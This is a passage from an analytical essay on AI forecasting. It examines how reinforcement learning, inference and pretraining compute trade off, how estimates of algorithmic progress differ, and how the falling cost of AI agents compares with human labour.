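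Epoch AI compared ScaleRL with a recipe close to DeepSeek's, which uses a method called GRPO. The GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts hit the length limit before reaching an answer, so it is a poor proxy for OpenAI's methods, which kept working over 4 OOMs. When Khatri and colleagues started from the full ScaleRL recipe and reversed one choice at a time, this mainly affected efficiency and hardly moved the ceiling. For example, returning to an older training objective lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77.

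Some single changes matter a lot when the rest of the recipe is poor. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early version from 52% to 61%. The study therefore supports Epoch AI's general point that the return to RL compute depends on the method. We can't infer from it whether the return at OpenAI has doubled, especially as Grok 4's RL may have used on the order of a thousand times more compute than the study's longest run.

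### Scaling studies from 2026

Later studies have examined what else changes the slope. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* covers the effect of the base model. The study pretrained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles, using 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Chess made it affordable to vary both stages, which would cost far too much with a leading language model.

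Within the tested range, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles the model solved on its first attempt. That amount grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. The same pattern held in mathematics when RL was applied to 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, which had been pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

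If this holds for large models, Ord's slope is specific to the base model behind o1, and the same tenfold increase in RL would produce a larger gain on a base model with more pretraining. But the experiments are very small. The chess models received at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, hundreds of times less than R1. The researchers call the trend local, and it failed on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered. They fitted a straight line because only the models with 20 million parameters trained for long enough to fit an S-curve and estimate a ceiling.

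Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the straight line with the S-curve. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

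The straight line and the S-curve were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps, and both fitted extremely well. After that, the model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on both subjects began to level off, so the S-curve predicted its average score better and the straight line increasingly overestimated it. Predictions for mathematics were accurate in both cases, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Earlier studies had mostly tested their predictions on problems like those used in training, which is the easier case.

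Cheng and colleagues also analyzed a simplified model in which RL makes a language model more likely to choose reasoning strategies that work. They showed mathematically that both curves are good approximations over a short range, so the early fits can't show which one is right. A straight line through a few points, like Ord's, is consistent with a curve that is about to flatten.

Their results also complicate the exchange between RL and inference. In mathematics especially, RL usually made the model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. RL had narrowed the range of strategies the model tried, from an average of 3.2 per question to 2.7 on a sample of 240 questions. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model could rarely solve, RL raised success on the first attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts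 from 34% to 51%. Ten times more RL can thus raise or lower the value of extra inference, depending on the task and on how many attempts the developer plans to run.

There is a little evidence from a leading developer. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, cited by Cheng and colleagues, shows scores on the training tasks rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Those scores don't show how much the model improved on anything else.

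Part of the difficulty is that most of these experiments hold the model fixed. Pretraining would also level off if a small model were trained on ever more text, but developers usually enlarge the model as they add compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies RL outside language models, found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute. A fair test of how much an OOM of RL compute helps would adjust all three as compute grows. The language-model studies have so far confirmed their predictions only up to two or three times the compute they fitted, which is less than half an OOM further.

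## Can pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference be added into one number?

To add pretraining, RL and inference into one count, a forecaster needs exchange rates between them. The published rates count ten times more inference compute as 0.5 to 1 OOM of pretraining, and ten times more RL compute as about a third of an OOM. The inference rate comes mostly from techniques older than reasoning models, and the RL rate comes from a few charts by one company. These rates give a believable total for the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but the total changes by more than an OOM depending on where the forecaster starts counting RL.

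### Jones's board game

The oldest of these rates comes from Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, and the number of positions it examines determines its test-time compute. After training, Jones varied that number from 1 to 512.

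On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut test-time compute about 15-fold without weakening the play, until the search was down to a single position. Since log₁₀(15) ≈ 1.18, an OOM of training compute replaces about 1.18 OOMs of test-time compute, and an OOM of test-time compute replaces 1 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.85 OOM of training compute. Jones was surprised that the two were so easy to exchange. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the play in all of them.

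In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner applied this result to language models. He reasoned that 4 more OOMs of test-time compute, enough for what he called several months of thinking, might be equivalent to about 3 OOMs of pretraining, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Dividing 4 by 1.2 gives 3.3, which he rounded down. This was a long extrapolation, since Jones's largest networks took about 10¹⁷ operations to train, some 8 OOMs less than GPT-4, and searching a game tree is quite unlike writing a chain of thought.

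### The 0.7 rule

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for Epoch AI, repeated the Hex experiment and found that the rate changes with the strength of the player. They fitted playing strength with the formula

strength = E + σ₁(log C) + σ₂(log M)

where C is training compute, M is the number of positions searched, E is a constant and each σ is an S-shaped curve. In the middle of the curves, where both are nearly straight, an OOM of either kind of compute adds a fixed amount, and the formula becomes a weighted sum. Near the ends, another OOM adds almost nothing.

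Among weak players, 1.6 OOMs of search replaced 1 OOM of training, so an OOM of search was worth about 0.6 OOM of training. Among strong players, 1.1 OOMs of search replaced 1.6 OOMs of training, so an OOM of search was worth about 1.5 OOMs of training. Larger networks could not reach perfect play without more search, so search became more valuable as play improved. At perfect play, neither kind of compute could replace the other.

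For language models, Villalobos and Atkinson gave ranges that depend on the task. The last column shows the training compute saved divided by the inference compute used.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute saved | Value of an OOM of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need particular facts or very specific skills | 1–2 OOMs | about 1 OOM | 0.5–1 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 2–3 OOMs | about 2 OOMs | 0.7–1 |
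| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts, such as formal proofs | 5–6 OOMs | 3–4 OOMs | 0.5–0.8 |

They published these ranges more than a year before o1. Their comparison of techniques includes figures for methods such as repeated sampling, but none for chain of thought, which reasoning models depend on.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drew on both works and proposed a rule of thumb:

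effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining + 0.7 × OOMs of inference

A hundred times more inference would then be worth 1.4 OOMs, or 25 times more pretraining compute. Ord gave a range of 0.5 to 1 for the weight, so the same increase could be worth 10 to 100 times more pretraining compute. He also imagined a 4-OOM increase in inference making a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. His formula gives about 6 × 10²⁶ for that case, and his range of weights gives 10²⁶ to 10²⁸.

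Ord warned against relying too much on such formulas, because the benefit of inference depends on the task and many ways of using it reach a plateau. His revised version in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) keeps the range, removes the formula from that passage, and adds that gains often level off after a few OOMs.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped benchmark results for reasoning models by training compute and tokens used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,000. That is a 14-fold difference, or 1.2 OOMs, which makes an OOM of inference worth 0.86 OOMs of training compute, almost exactly what Jones found in Hex. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, which is inconsistent with his token counts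 but would make an OOM of inference worth 0.7, matching Ord's rule.

That agreement depends on counting tokens instead of operations. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it takes less compute to generate each token. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that one inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute. The smaller model would then need about a third as much compute per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. That is 0.7 OOM, which raises the value of an OOM of inference compute to about 1.5 OOMs of training compute. Each of Ruiloba Portilla's groups also mixes models of different ages, so better methods may account for some of the gap he attributes to training compute.

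### A weight for reinforcement learning

In his essay on RL, Ord extended the exchange to RL. He took a 100-fold increase in pretraining, the size of each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and asked how much of the other two would give a similar boost. He called the answer an "educated guess":

100x pretraining ≈ 1,000x inference ≈ 1,000,000x RL

In OOMs, this is 2 ≈ 3 ≈ 6. Dividing 2 by each number gives the weights. If P, I and R are the OOMs by which a developer increases pretraining, inference and RL compute,

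effective OOMs = P + ⅔ × I + ⅓ × R

For the step from pretraining to inference, Ord cites Jones as well as Villalobos and Atkinson. Jones's rate gives 15² = 225x, well short of Ord's 1,000x. Villalobos and Atkinson give a range of 100x to 1,000x for reasoning tasks, so Ord's figure is at the pessimistic end. The choice of rate also affects the RL figure, because Ord gets it by doubling the number of OOMs for inference. With Jones's rate, one GPT-sized step would take about 50,000x more RL compute, which is still a very large increase but a twentieth of Ord's figure.

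The doubling comes from the slopes of OpenAI's charts. The errors considered earlier, of a few points in reading mathematics exam scores from these charts, would put RL's weight between about 0.25 and 0.45. If better training methods have doubled RL's slope since o1, as Epoch AI thinks possible, RL would have the same weight as inference, ⅔. Ord's figure of ⅓ is a reasonable central guess for the methods behind o1 and o3, but it can't be more exact than the two estimates he combined.

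### Counts that give reasoning no term of its own

Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain combines RL and inference in one figure. Its central estimate is equivalent to 10 times the pretraining compute, or 1 OOM, with a range of 1 to 100 times (0 to 2 OOMs). A forecaster using this figure adds about 1 OOM once, when a developer moves from ordinary models to reasoning models, and doesn't need to know how much RL compute the developer used.

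The figure depends on the benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond, a difference of 0.6 OOM. Epoch AI also ignored improvements in pretraining methods when it related older models' scores to their compute, which could make the reasoning gain look too small. For large gains, the equivalent pretraining run is hypothetical, because developers don't have enough text to train a leading model many OOMs larger than Grok 4.

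The Claude comparison allows a rough check of Ord's weight of 0.7 for inference. Extended thinking multiplied the model's output by 10 to 20 (1 to 1.3 OOMs) and produced about half of a 1-OOM gain, so each OOM of tokens was worth 0.4 to 0.5 OOMs. If inference is credited with the whole gain, the extra tokens the model wrote with extended thinking off must be counted too. Output then rose 20- to 60-fold, and each OOM of tokens was worth 0.6 to 0.8. Ord's weight is therefore about right if longer answers explain the whole gain and too high if training explains half of it.

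The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has no need for such weights. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) continues a line of forecasting models that multiply training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute. In OOMs, the count has two terms:

effective OOMs = OOMs of training compute + OOMs of software efficiency

The project's model counts better pretraining, RL and longer chains of thought as software efficiency, which provides most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations. This avoids counting a gain twice, but it mixes steady improvements with one-time changes such as the arrival of reasoning models. The model also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and its developers say that many of its values are guesses.

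The table applies each count to the same hypothetical model, which has the same pretraining as its predecessor but 30 times longer answers (1.5 OOMs) and 100 times more RL compute.

| Count | Treatment of RL and inference | Pretraining-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's, 2024 | Inference ÷ 1.2, left out of his total; no term for RL | 1.2 OOMs |
| Ord's rule, early 2025 | 0.7 × inference; no term for RL | 1.0 OOM |
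| Ord's chain, late 2025 | ⅔ × inference + ⅓ × RL | 1.7 OOMs |
| Epoch AI's, 2025 | One gain for becoming a reasoning model | about 1 OOM (0 to 2), or none if the predecessor was already one |
| AI Futures Project's, 2025 | Part of software efficiency | no separate figure |

The first four counts agree to within a factor of five in compute, partly because they share sources. Ord and Aschenbrenner both used Jones, and Ord also used Villalobos and Atkinson. Only Epoch AI's figure comes from directly comparing reasoning models with ordinary language models.

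### The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Project's model, has said that the model puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 10,000 times more effective compute, or 4 OOMs. The 2024 method can account for about 1.6 of these. GPT-5's training compute of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2.4 times GPT-4's, or 0.4 OOM. Algorithmic efficiency, at Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOM a year for 2.4 years, adds 1.2 OOMs.

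residual = 4.0 − 0.4 − (0.5 × 2.4) = 2.4 OOMs

A forecaster who kept to the 2024 rates for physical compute and algorithmic progress would have expected only 1.6 of the 4 OOMs. The remaining factor of about 250 in effective compute is larger than those two contributions combined.

The reasoning gain alone does not fill the residual. At Epoch AI's central estimate it covers 1 OOM and leaves 1.4, and at the top of the range it leaves 0.4. Older post-training techniques could fill some of the rest. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that these techniques typically give a gain equivalent to 5 to 30 times the compute, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs each, on the benchmarks they suit. Adding one of them to the central reasoning gain gives 1.7 to 2.5 OOMs, which fills the residual only at the upper end. But GPT-4 already had some of this post-training at its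 release, and Villalobos and Atkinson expect two techniques together to give less than the sum of their separate gains, especially if they work in the same way.

Ord's weights get closer to the total. His estimate that developers had scaled RL a millionfold by October 2025 gives R = 6. Suppose GPT-5 also writes 30 times as many tokens as GPT-4, roughly the increase he found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the old rate for algorithms added, the sum is

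0.4 + 1.2 + (⅔ × 1.5) + (⅓ × 6) = 4.6 OOMs

This is 0.6 OOM above the AI Futures figure, but the apparent agreement between these two quite different methods depends on an arbitrary starting point for the RL term. GPT-4 had none of this kind of RL, and the number of tenfold steps up from zero is undefined. Ord counts from the earliest version of o1 on OpenAI's chart. If he counted from the released o1, R would be 2, with 1 OOM to o3 and, by his inference, 1 more to GPT-5, and the sum would fall to 3.3. That count would also leave out the gain from GPT-4 to o1, which the formula can't express in OOMs of RL.

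The sum also counts some compute twice. Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 covers all of its training, including RL. If half of that were RL, GPT-5's pretraining compute would be less than 0.1 OOM above GPT-4's, instead of 0.4.

The 4 OOMs are uncertain too. They come from a forecasting model that relies on an estimated rate of software progress, and nobody has measured how much compute GPT-4's methods would need to match GPT-5. The residual of 2.4 OOMs arises mostly because the AI Futures Project thinks software improved faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. To explain the whole residual, software would have had to supply 3.6 OOMs in 2.4 years, or 1.5 OOMs (about 32x) a year.

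### Why estimates of algorithmic progress rose

Until 2025, 32x a year would have seemed far too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares three estimates that nearly agree. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a set performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly 3x a year. Amodei guessed about 4x a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3x a year from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI likewise says that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

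Higher estimates came from measuring how quickly newer models match older ones on benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put this catch-up rate at about 6x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* came from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its author took a series of capability levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. For each level, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. He then averaged the slopes, using weights based on his own judgement, and got 1.76 OOMs a year, which means the required compute halves every two months.

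| Estimate | Improvement per year | OOMs per year | Over the 2.4 years from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set performance, halving every eight months | 2.8x | 0.45 | 1.1 OOMs |
| Amodei's guess | about 4x | 0.6 | 1.4 OOMs |
| Catch-up, 2025 paper | about 6x | 0.8 | 1.9 OOMs |
| Catch-up, range from the discussion of MIRI's post | 16–26x | 1.2–1.4 | 2.9–3.4 OOMs |
| Catch-up, MIRI's weighted average | about 60x | 1.76 | 4.2 OOMs |
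| Needed for the AI Futures total | 32x | 1.5 | 3.6 OOMs |

Only the 60x estimate is large enough to account for all the software progress in the AI Futures total, though the upper end of the 16x to 26x range comes close.

Reasoning models explain part of the increase. Benchmark scores include gains from RL that an estimate based on how well models predict text would mostly miss. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. The author replied that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, as the Transformer was, but conceded that the comparison might be unfair if the later models used more inference compute to reach their scores.

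The size of this effect depends on how many years the data cover. If reasoning added 1 OOM and the models in the fit span two years, it accounts for 0.5 OOM a year. Removing it would lower MIRI's rate from 60x to about 18x a year. Removing 2 OOMs, the top of Epoch AI's range, over the same two years would leave about 6x a year. That is still twice the older estimates, so reasoning probably can't explain the whole difference.

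New network designs don't seem to explain much of it either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments that removed or varied important innovations one at a time. Most of the innovations tested improve efficiency by the same small factor at every model size, and together they give less than a 10-fold gain, under 10% of the total improvement. Changes whose benefit grows with compute, such as the Transformer, gave larger gains. The worked count, however, assumes that efficiency kept improving by 0.5 OOM a year while OpenAI barely increased its training compute. If some of that improvement required larger training runs, GPT-5 got less than 1.2 OOMs from it and the residual is larger than 2.4 OOMs.

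Catch-up rates may also look high because developers tune later models to do well on benchmarks, or because the questions leak into the training data. Counting only a small model's own training compute leaves out the compute used to train any larger model it learned from. This makes the small model look very efficient, but a developer building the world's most capable model has no better model to learn from. Catch-up rates are a good guide to how soon others can match GPT-5 at low cost, but they probably overstate how fast software improves the leading models. Forecasts of those models should therefore discount the 60x figure heavily.

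### When the terms don't add

Ord's formula can be tested by plotting a model's score against the number of tokens it uses. If RL and inference simply add, more RL moves this curve sideways by the same distance at every score. The comparison of o1 with o3 fits this pattern, since o3 needed about a third as many tokens to match o1 across the range OpenAI plotted. Adding the terms seems fair when comparing two reasoning models on the same kind of question.

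The step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model is different. Extra inference barely raised GPT-4o's AIME score but raised o1's steeply. RL had changed what extra inference was worth, and a formula with a fixed weight for inference can't include that. It would need another term that multiplies I by R:

effective OOMs = P + a × I + b × R + c × I × R

The weights a and b come from changing one kind of compute while holding the other fixed, so c can't be inferred from them. On mathematics, c could be negative when the extra inference consists of repeated attempts, because RL narrowed the range of strategies that Cheng and colleagues' model tried.

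Hard tasks are another problem for a single total. By Ord's rates, the 4 OOMs between GPT-4 and GPT-5 are worth 6 OOMs of inference, so an older model with a million times more compute per question should match GPT-5. METR's curves contradict this for long software tasks. GPT-4o's curve levels off at tasks of around ten minutes while GPT-5's continues past two hours, so no sideways shift can make the two curves line up.

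Ruiloba Portilla's data show the same dependence on the task for two models released together. OpenAI used nine times as much training compute for gpt-oss-120b as for gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model also gained about five times as many points from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model's advantage in points per token was generally greater on harder benchmarks, though not always. A single weight for inference is therefore an average over the tasks the forecaster chose, and is probably too high for a small model on hard tasks.

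Forecasters can reduce the error by using the weights only over a few OOMs of inference, on tasks the model can already sometimes do. They also have to choose between a separate term for reasoning and a rate of software progress that includes it. Using both for GPT-5 would add together MIRI's 4.2 OOMs, 0.4 from physical compute and 3 from Ord's terms for inference and RL. The total of 7.6 OOMs would be about 4,000 times the effective compute that the AI Futures Project estimates.

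## Does it matter that inference is paid for on every use?

An exchange rate treats training and inference compute as interchangeable, but developers pay for them differently. A developer pays for training once and can divide the cost among all of the model's users. It pays for inference again with every answer:

cost per answer = training cost ÷ number of answers + cost of generating one answer

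### Thirty times longer, a million times over

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and each answer costs the developer one cent, or $10,000 for a million answers. If the developer improves the answers by letting the model write 30 times as much, a million answers cost $300,000. The extra $290,000 is about what DeepSeek spent to turn its base model into R1 ($294,000). At a million answers, the two ways of improving a model therefore cost about the same. Beyond that, the longer answers cost more, because the training is paid for only once.

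| Answers served | $294,000 of training, per answer | Longer answers, extra cost per answer | Longer answers, extra cost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 29 cents | 29 cents | $290,000 |
| 100 million | 0.3 cents | 29 cents | $29 million |
| 1 billion | 0.03 cents | 29 cents | $290 million |

Ord argues that the first reasoning models shifted costs toward inference. He estimates that RL made them only about 1% more expensive to train, but that their best results required roughly 30 times as much inference. Leading developers already spent more on running their models than they had on training them, and he notes that the extra cost "can't be made up in volume". The comparison with training holds only for final training runs, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent much more in 2024 on research and development compute than on running models for users.

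Two things reduce this difference. Most questions don't need the longest chain of thought, so a developer that varies the length of answers pays 30 times as much only for hard questions. Extra training compute also raises the cost of each use if it goes into a larger model. By Villalobos and Atkinson's square-root rule, ten times more training compute makes each token about three times as expensive to generate. That is still much less than 30 times, so pretraining becomes more attractive again once a model has enough users.

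### What an agent costs per hour

The recurring cost matters most for agents, which may generate millions of tokens on one task. Ord points out that since GPT-2, the number of parameters in leading models has grown about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. Better methods and chips have offset some of the added cost, but he suspected that the cost of achieving the best performance on METR's software tasks had still risen exponentially.

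In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compared agents with human engineers in December 2025. He defined an agent's hourly cost as

hourly cost = cost of attempting a task ÷ time the task takes a skilled human.

If tasks get three times longer each year and the cost of attempting them also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. It rises only if costs grow faster than task length.

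We can't answer this question from METR's total spending on each model, because METR keeps increasing the budget until performance stops improving, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to reach that point. Ord instead used METR's chart of time horizon against budget from its GPT-5 evaluation. He found the point on each model's curve where the cost per hour of task length is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less additional task length than the average dollar before it.

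| Agent or worker | Task length | Hourly cost | Cost of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | not given | $0.40 | not given |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | not given | $13 | not given |
| o3, sweet spot | not given | $40 | not given |
| o3, full time horizon | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| Human engineer | any | $120 | $90 for 45 minutes, $240 for 2 hours |

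GPT-5's two-hour task is 2.7 times as long as its 45-minute task but costs about 25 times as much. On the two-hour task, GPT-5 costs as much as the engineer, $240, and fails half the time. If the engineer does the task whenever GPT-5 fails, the average cost is $240 + ½ × $240 = $360, so using the agent loses money even if checking its work is free. On the 45-minute task, the same calculation with a 50% success rate gives $10 + ½ × $90 = $55, well below the engineer's $90. An agent that succeeds with probability p saves money only if its hourly cost is less than p times the human's. At a 50% time horizon, that means less than $60 an hour, half the wage Ord used for comparison.

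Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than those of Anthropic and xAI. METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from the price of o1, and he thought the true costs might be several times lower. If GPT-5's cost were three times lower, it would be $40 an hour on two-hour tasks and pass the $60 test. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which suggests the original cost estimates were too high.

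Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at their sweet spots and near their plateaus. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable growth in inference spending, and that practical use will lag further behind the trend over time. He calls his evidence moderate, but it seems weaker than that. It covers a handful of models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date, so it doesn't show how fast the cost has risen.

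### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had looked only at models that were state of the art at release. The first model to reach a capability may be expensive, but later models reach it for much less. Developers can train a small model on a large model's reasoning, teach models to reason more concisely, generate each token more efficiently and buy better chips. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that these changes together cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

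Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. Token use fell by a factor of 8.6, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall per year (3^(12/8) ≈ 5), the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

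Epoch AI also gives a hypothetical case in which the first AI able to rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold each year, it would still be $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the decline could slow, because a model may need a minimum size to be a capable agent. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so benchmark data may exaggerate the savings.

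Larger datasets confirm that a fixed score gets cheaper quickly, and also support Ord's observation that the best scores get more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the benchmark. They then fitted

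log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where logit(score) is the score in log-odds and β₂ measures how the cost changes over time for a fixed score. Their main results cover only models that had the best score for their price when they appeared.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
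| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 13 |

A factor below 1 would mean that the cost rose, so the data on bug-fixing are consistent with no progress. That is a serious gap because bug-fixing is the closest of the three to the tasks in METR's chart. Lifland's example of Claude Opus 4.5, which needed a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's tokens for the same scores, suggests fast progress on bug-fixing too, though it compares only two models from one company. Lifland estimates that each Opus token cost 1 to 1.7 times as much as a Sonnet token, so the cost of reaching those scores fell three- to fivefold in about two months.

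Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how both trends can hold. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, the best score costs 10 times as much as before. The rise is less certain than the fall because their sample contains only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

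They also estimated how much of the progress came from paying more. Among the models with the best score for their price, holding cost constant roughly halved the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond but reduced it by less than a fifth on the other two benchmarks. Ord's concern therefore fits the science questions better than mathematics or code. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because RL improved performance in mathematics and code without raising the cost of answers as much.

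### Why one price index falls much more slowly

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a far smaller decline. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale. Zhu then used a regression, as statisticians do for computers, to estimate how the price per token changed at a constant level of capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

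The prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

This rate is so far below Epoch AI's because Zhu averages over the whole market, while Epoch AI assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu also measures the price per token, which misses savings from shorter answers. In the FrontierMath example, all of the savings came from using fewer tokens, and the price per token rose. A per-token measure can also overstate savings when newer models write longer answers. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but it counted only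 the price per token and now considers that estimate poor evidence for reasoning models.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew a result from the paper's first version because the data couldn't establish a decline. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The main index is sensitive to the capability scale. Leaving out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models but lowered the yearly decline from about 40% to 29%. A different way of handling errors in the scale raised the decline to about 59%.

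Epoch AI's later study supports its original claim. In *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed score had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. They used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and game skills and counted the tokens each model needed. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

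Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% a quarter, and that the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates equal annual declines of about 75-fold and 5-fold. The study can't rule out that developers tuned cheap models to these tests. Zhu's data can't be used to check the result, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some level.

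Prices can also fall without a new model. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% in July 2026 and attributed the cut to more efficient serving (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026).

### Capability at what price?

Ord's rising costs and Epoch AI's falling ones together determine how long people must wait between the first demonstration of a capability and its everyday use. If the first model to do a task costs k times as much as a human, and the cost then falls by a factor of f each year,

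waiting time in years = log(k) ÷ log(f).

The table's slow case is 1.7x a year, which is both Zhu's central estimate and the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the least capable models on GPQA Diamond.

| First price relative to human labour | Cost falls 1.7x a year | Cost falls 5x a year | Cost falls 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x (o3 on 1.5-hour tasks) | 2 years | 8 months | 6 months |
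| 10x | 4.3 years | 17 months | 1 year |
| 100x | 8.7 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |

If prices fall at Epoch AI's rates, even o3's high cost would delay its use by less than a year. The delay would grow if each new generation started further above the human price, as Ord expects, but with prices falling tenfold a year, the starting price would have to be ten times higher to add one year. Ord's worry is therefore much more serious if costs fall slowly on long agent tasks, for which there is the least data.

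A count of OOMs should therefore state whether it predicts when a capability will exist at any price or when it will cost less than human labour. These dates can be several years apart. The earlier date matters to a company that may pay $50,000 for a result it needs only once, and to people concerned with dangerous capabilities, who should care about the first model that has them. Forecasts of jobs, or of thousands of AI researchers working at once, should use the later date. Models with similar capability scores can also differ widely in price. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, but Sol cost about a third as much per task.

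One milestone the AI Futures Project forecasts is an automated coder, an AI that could take over all the coding at a leading AI company. Lifland says the project's definition includes efficiency requirements. A commenter on the forecast imagined an automated coder arriving in 2031 but becoming affordable only in 2035. Lifland replied that, under the project's definition, the automated coder would arrive in 2035, and the 2031 system would be a very expensive replication of its abilities.

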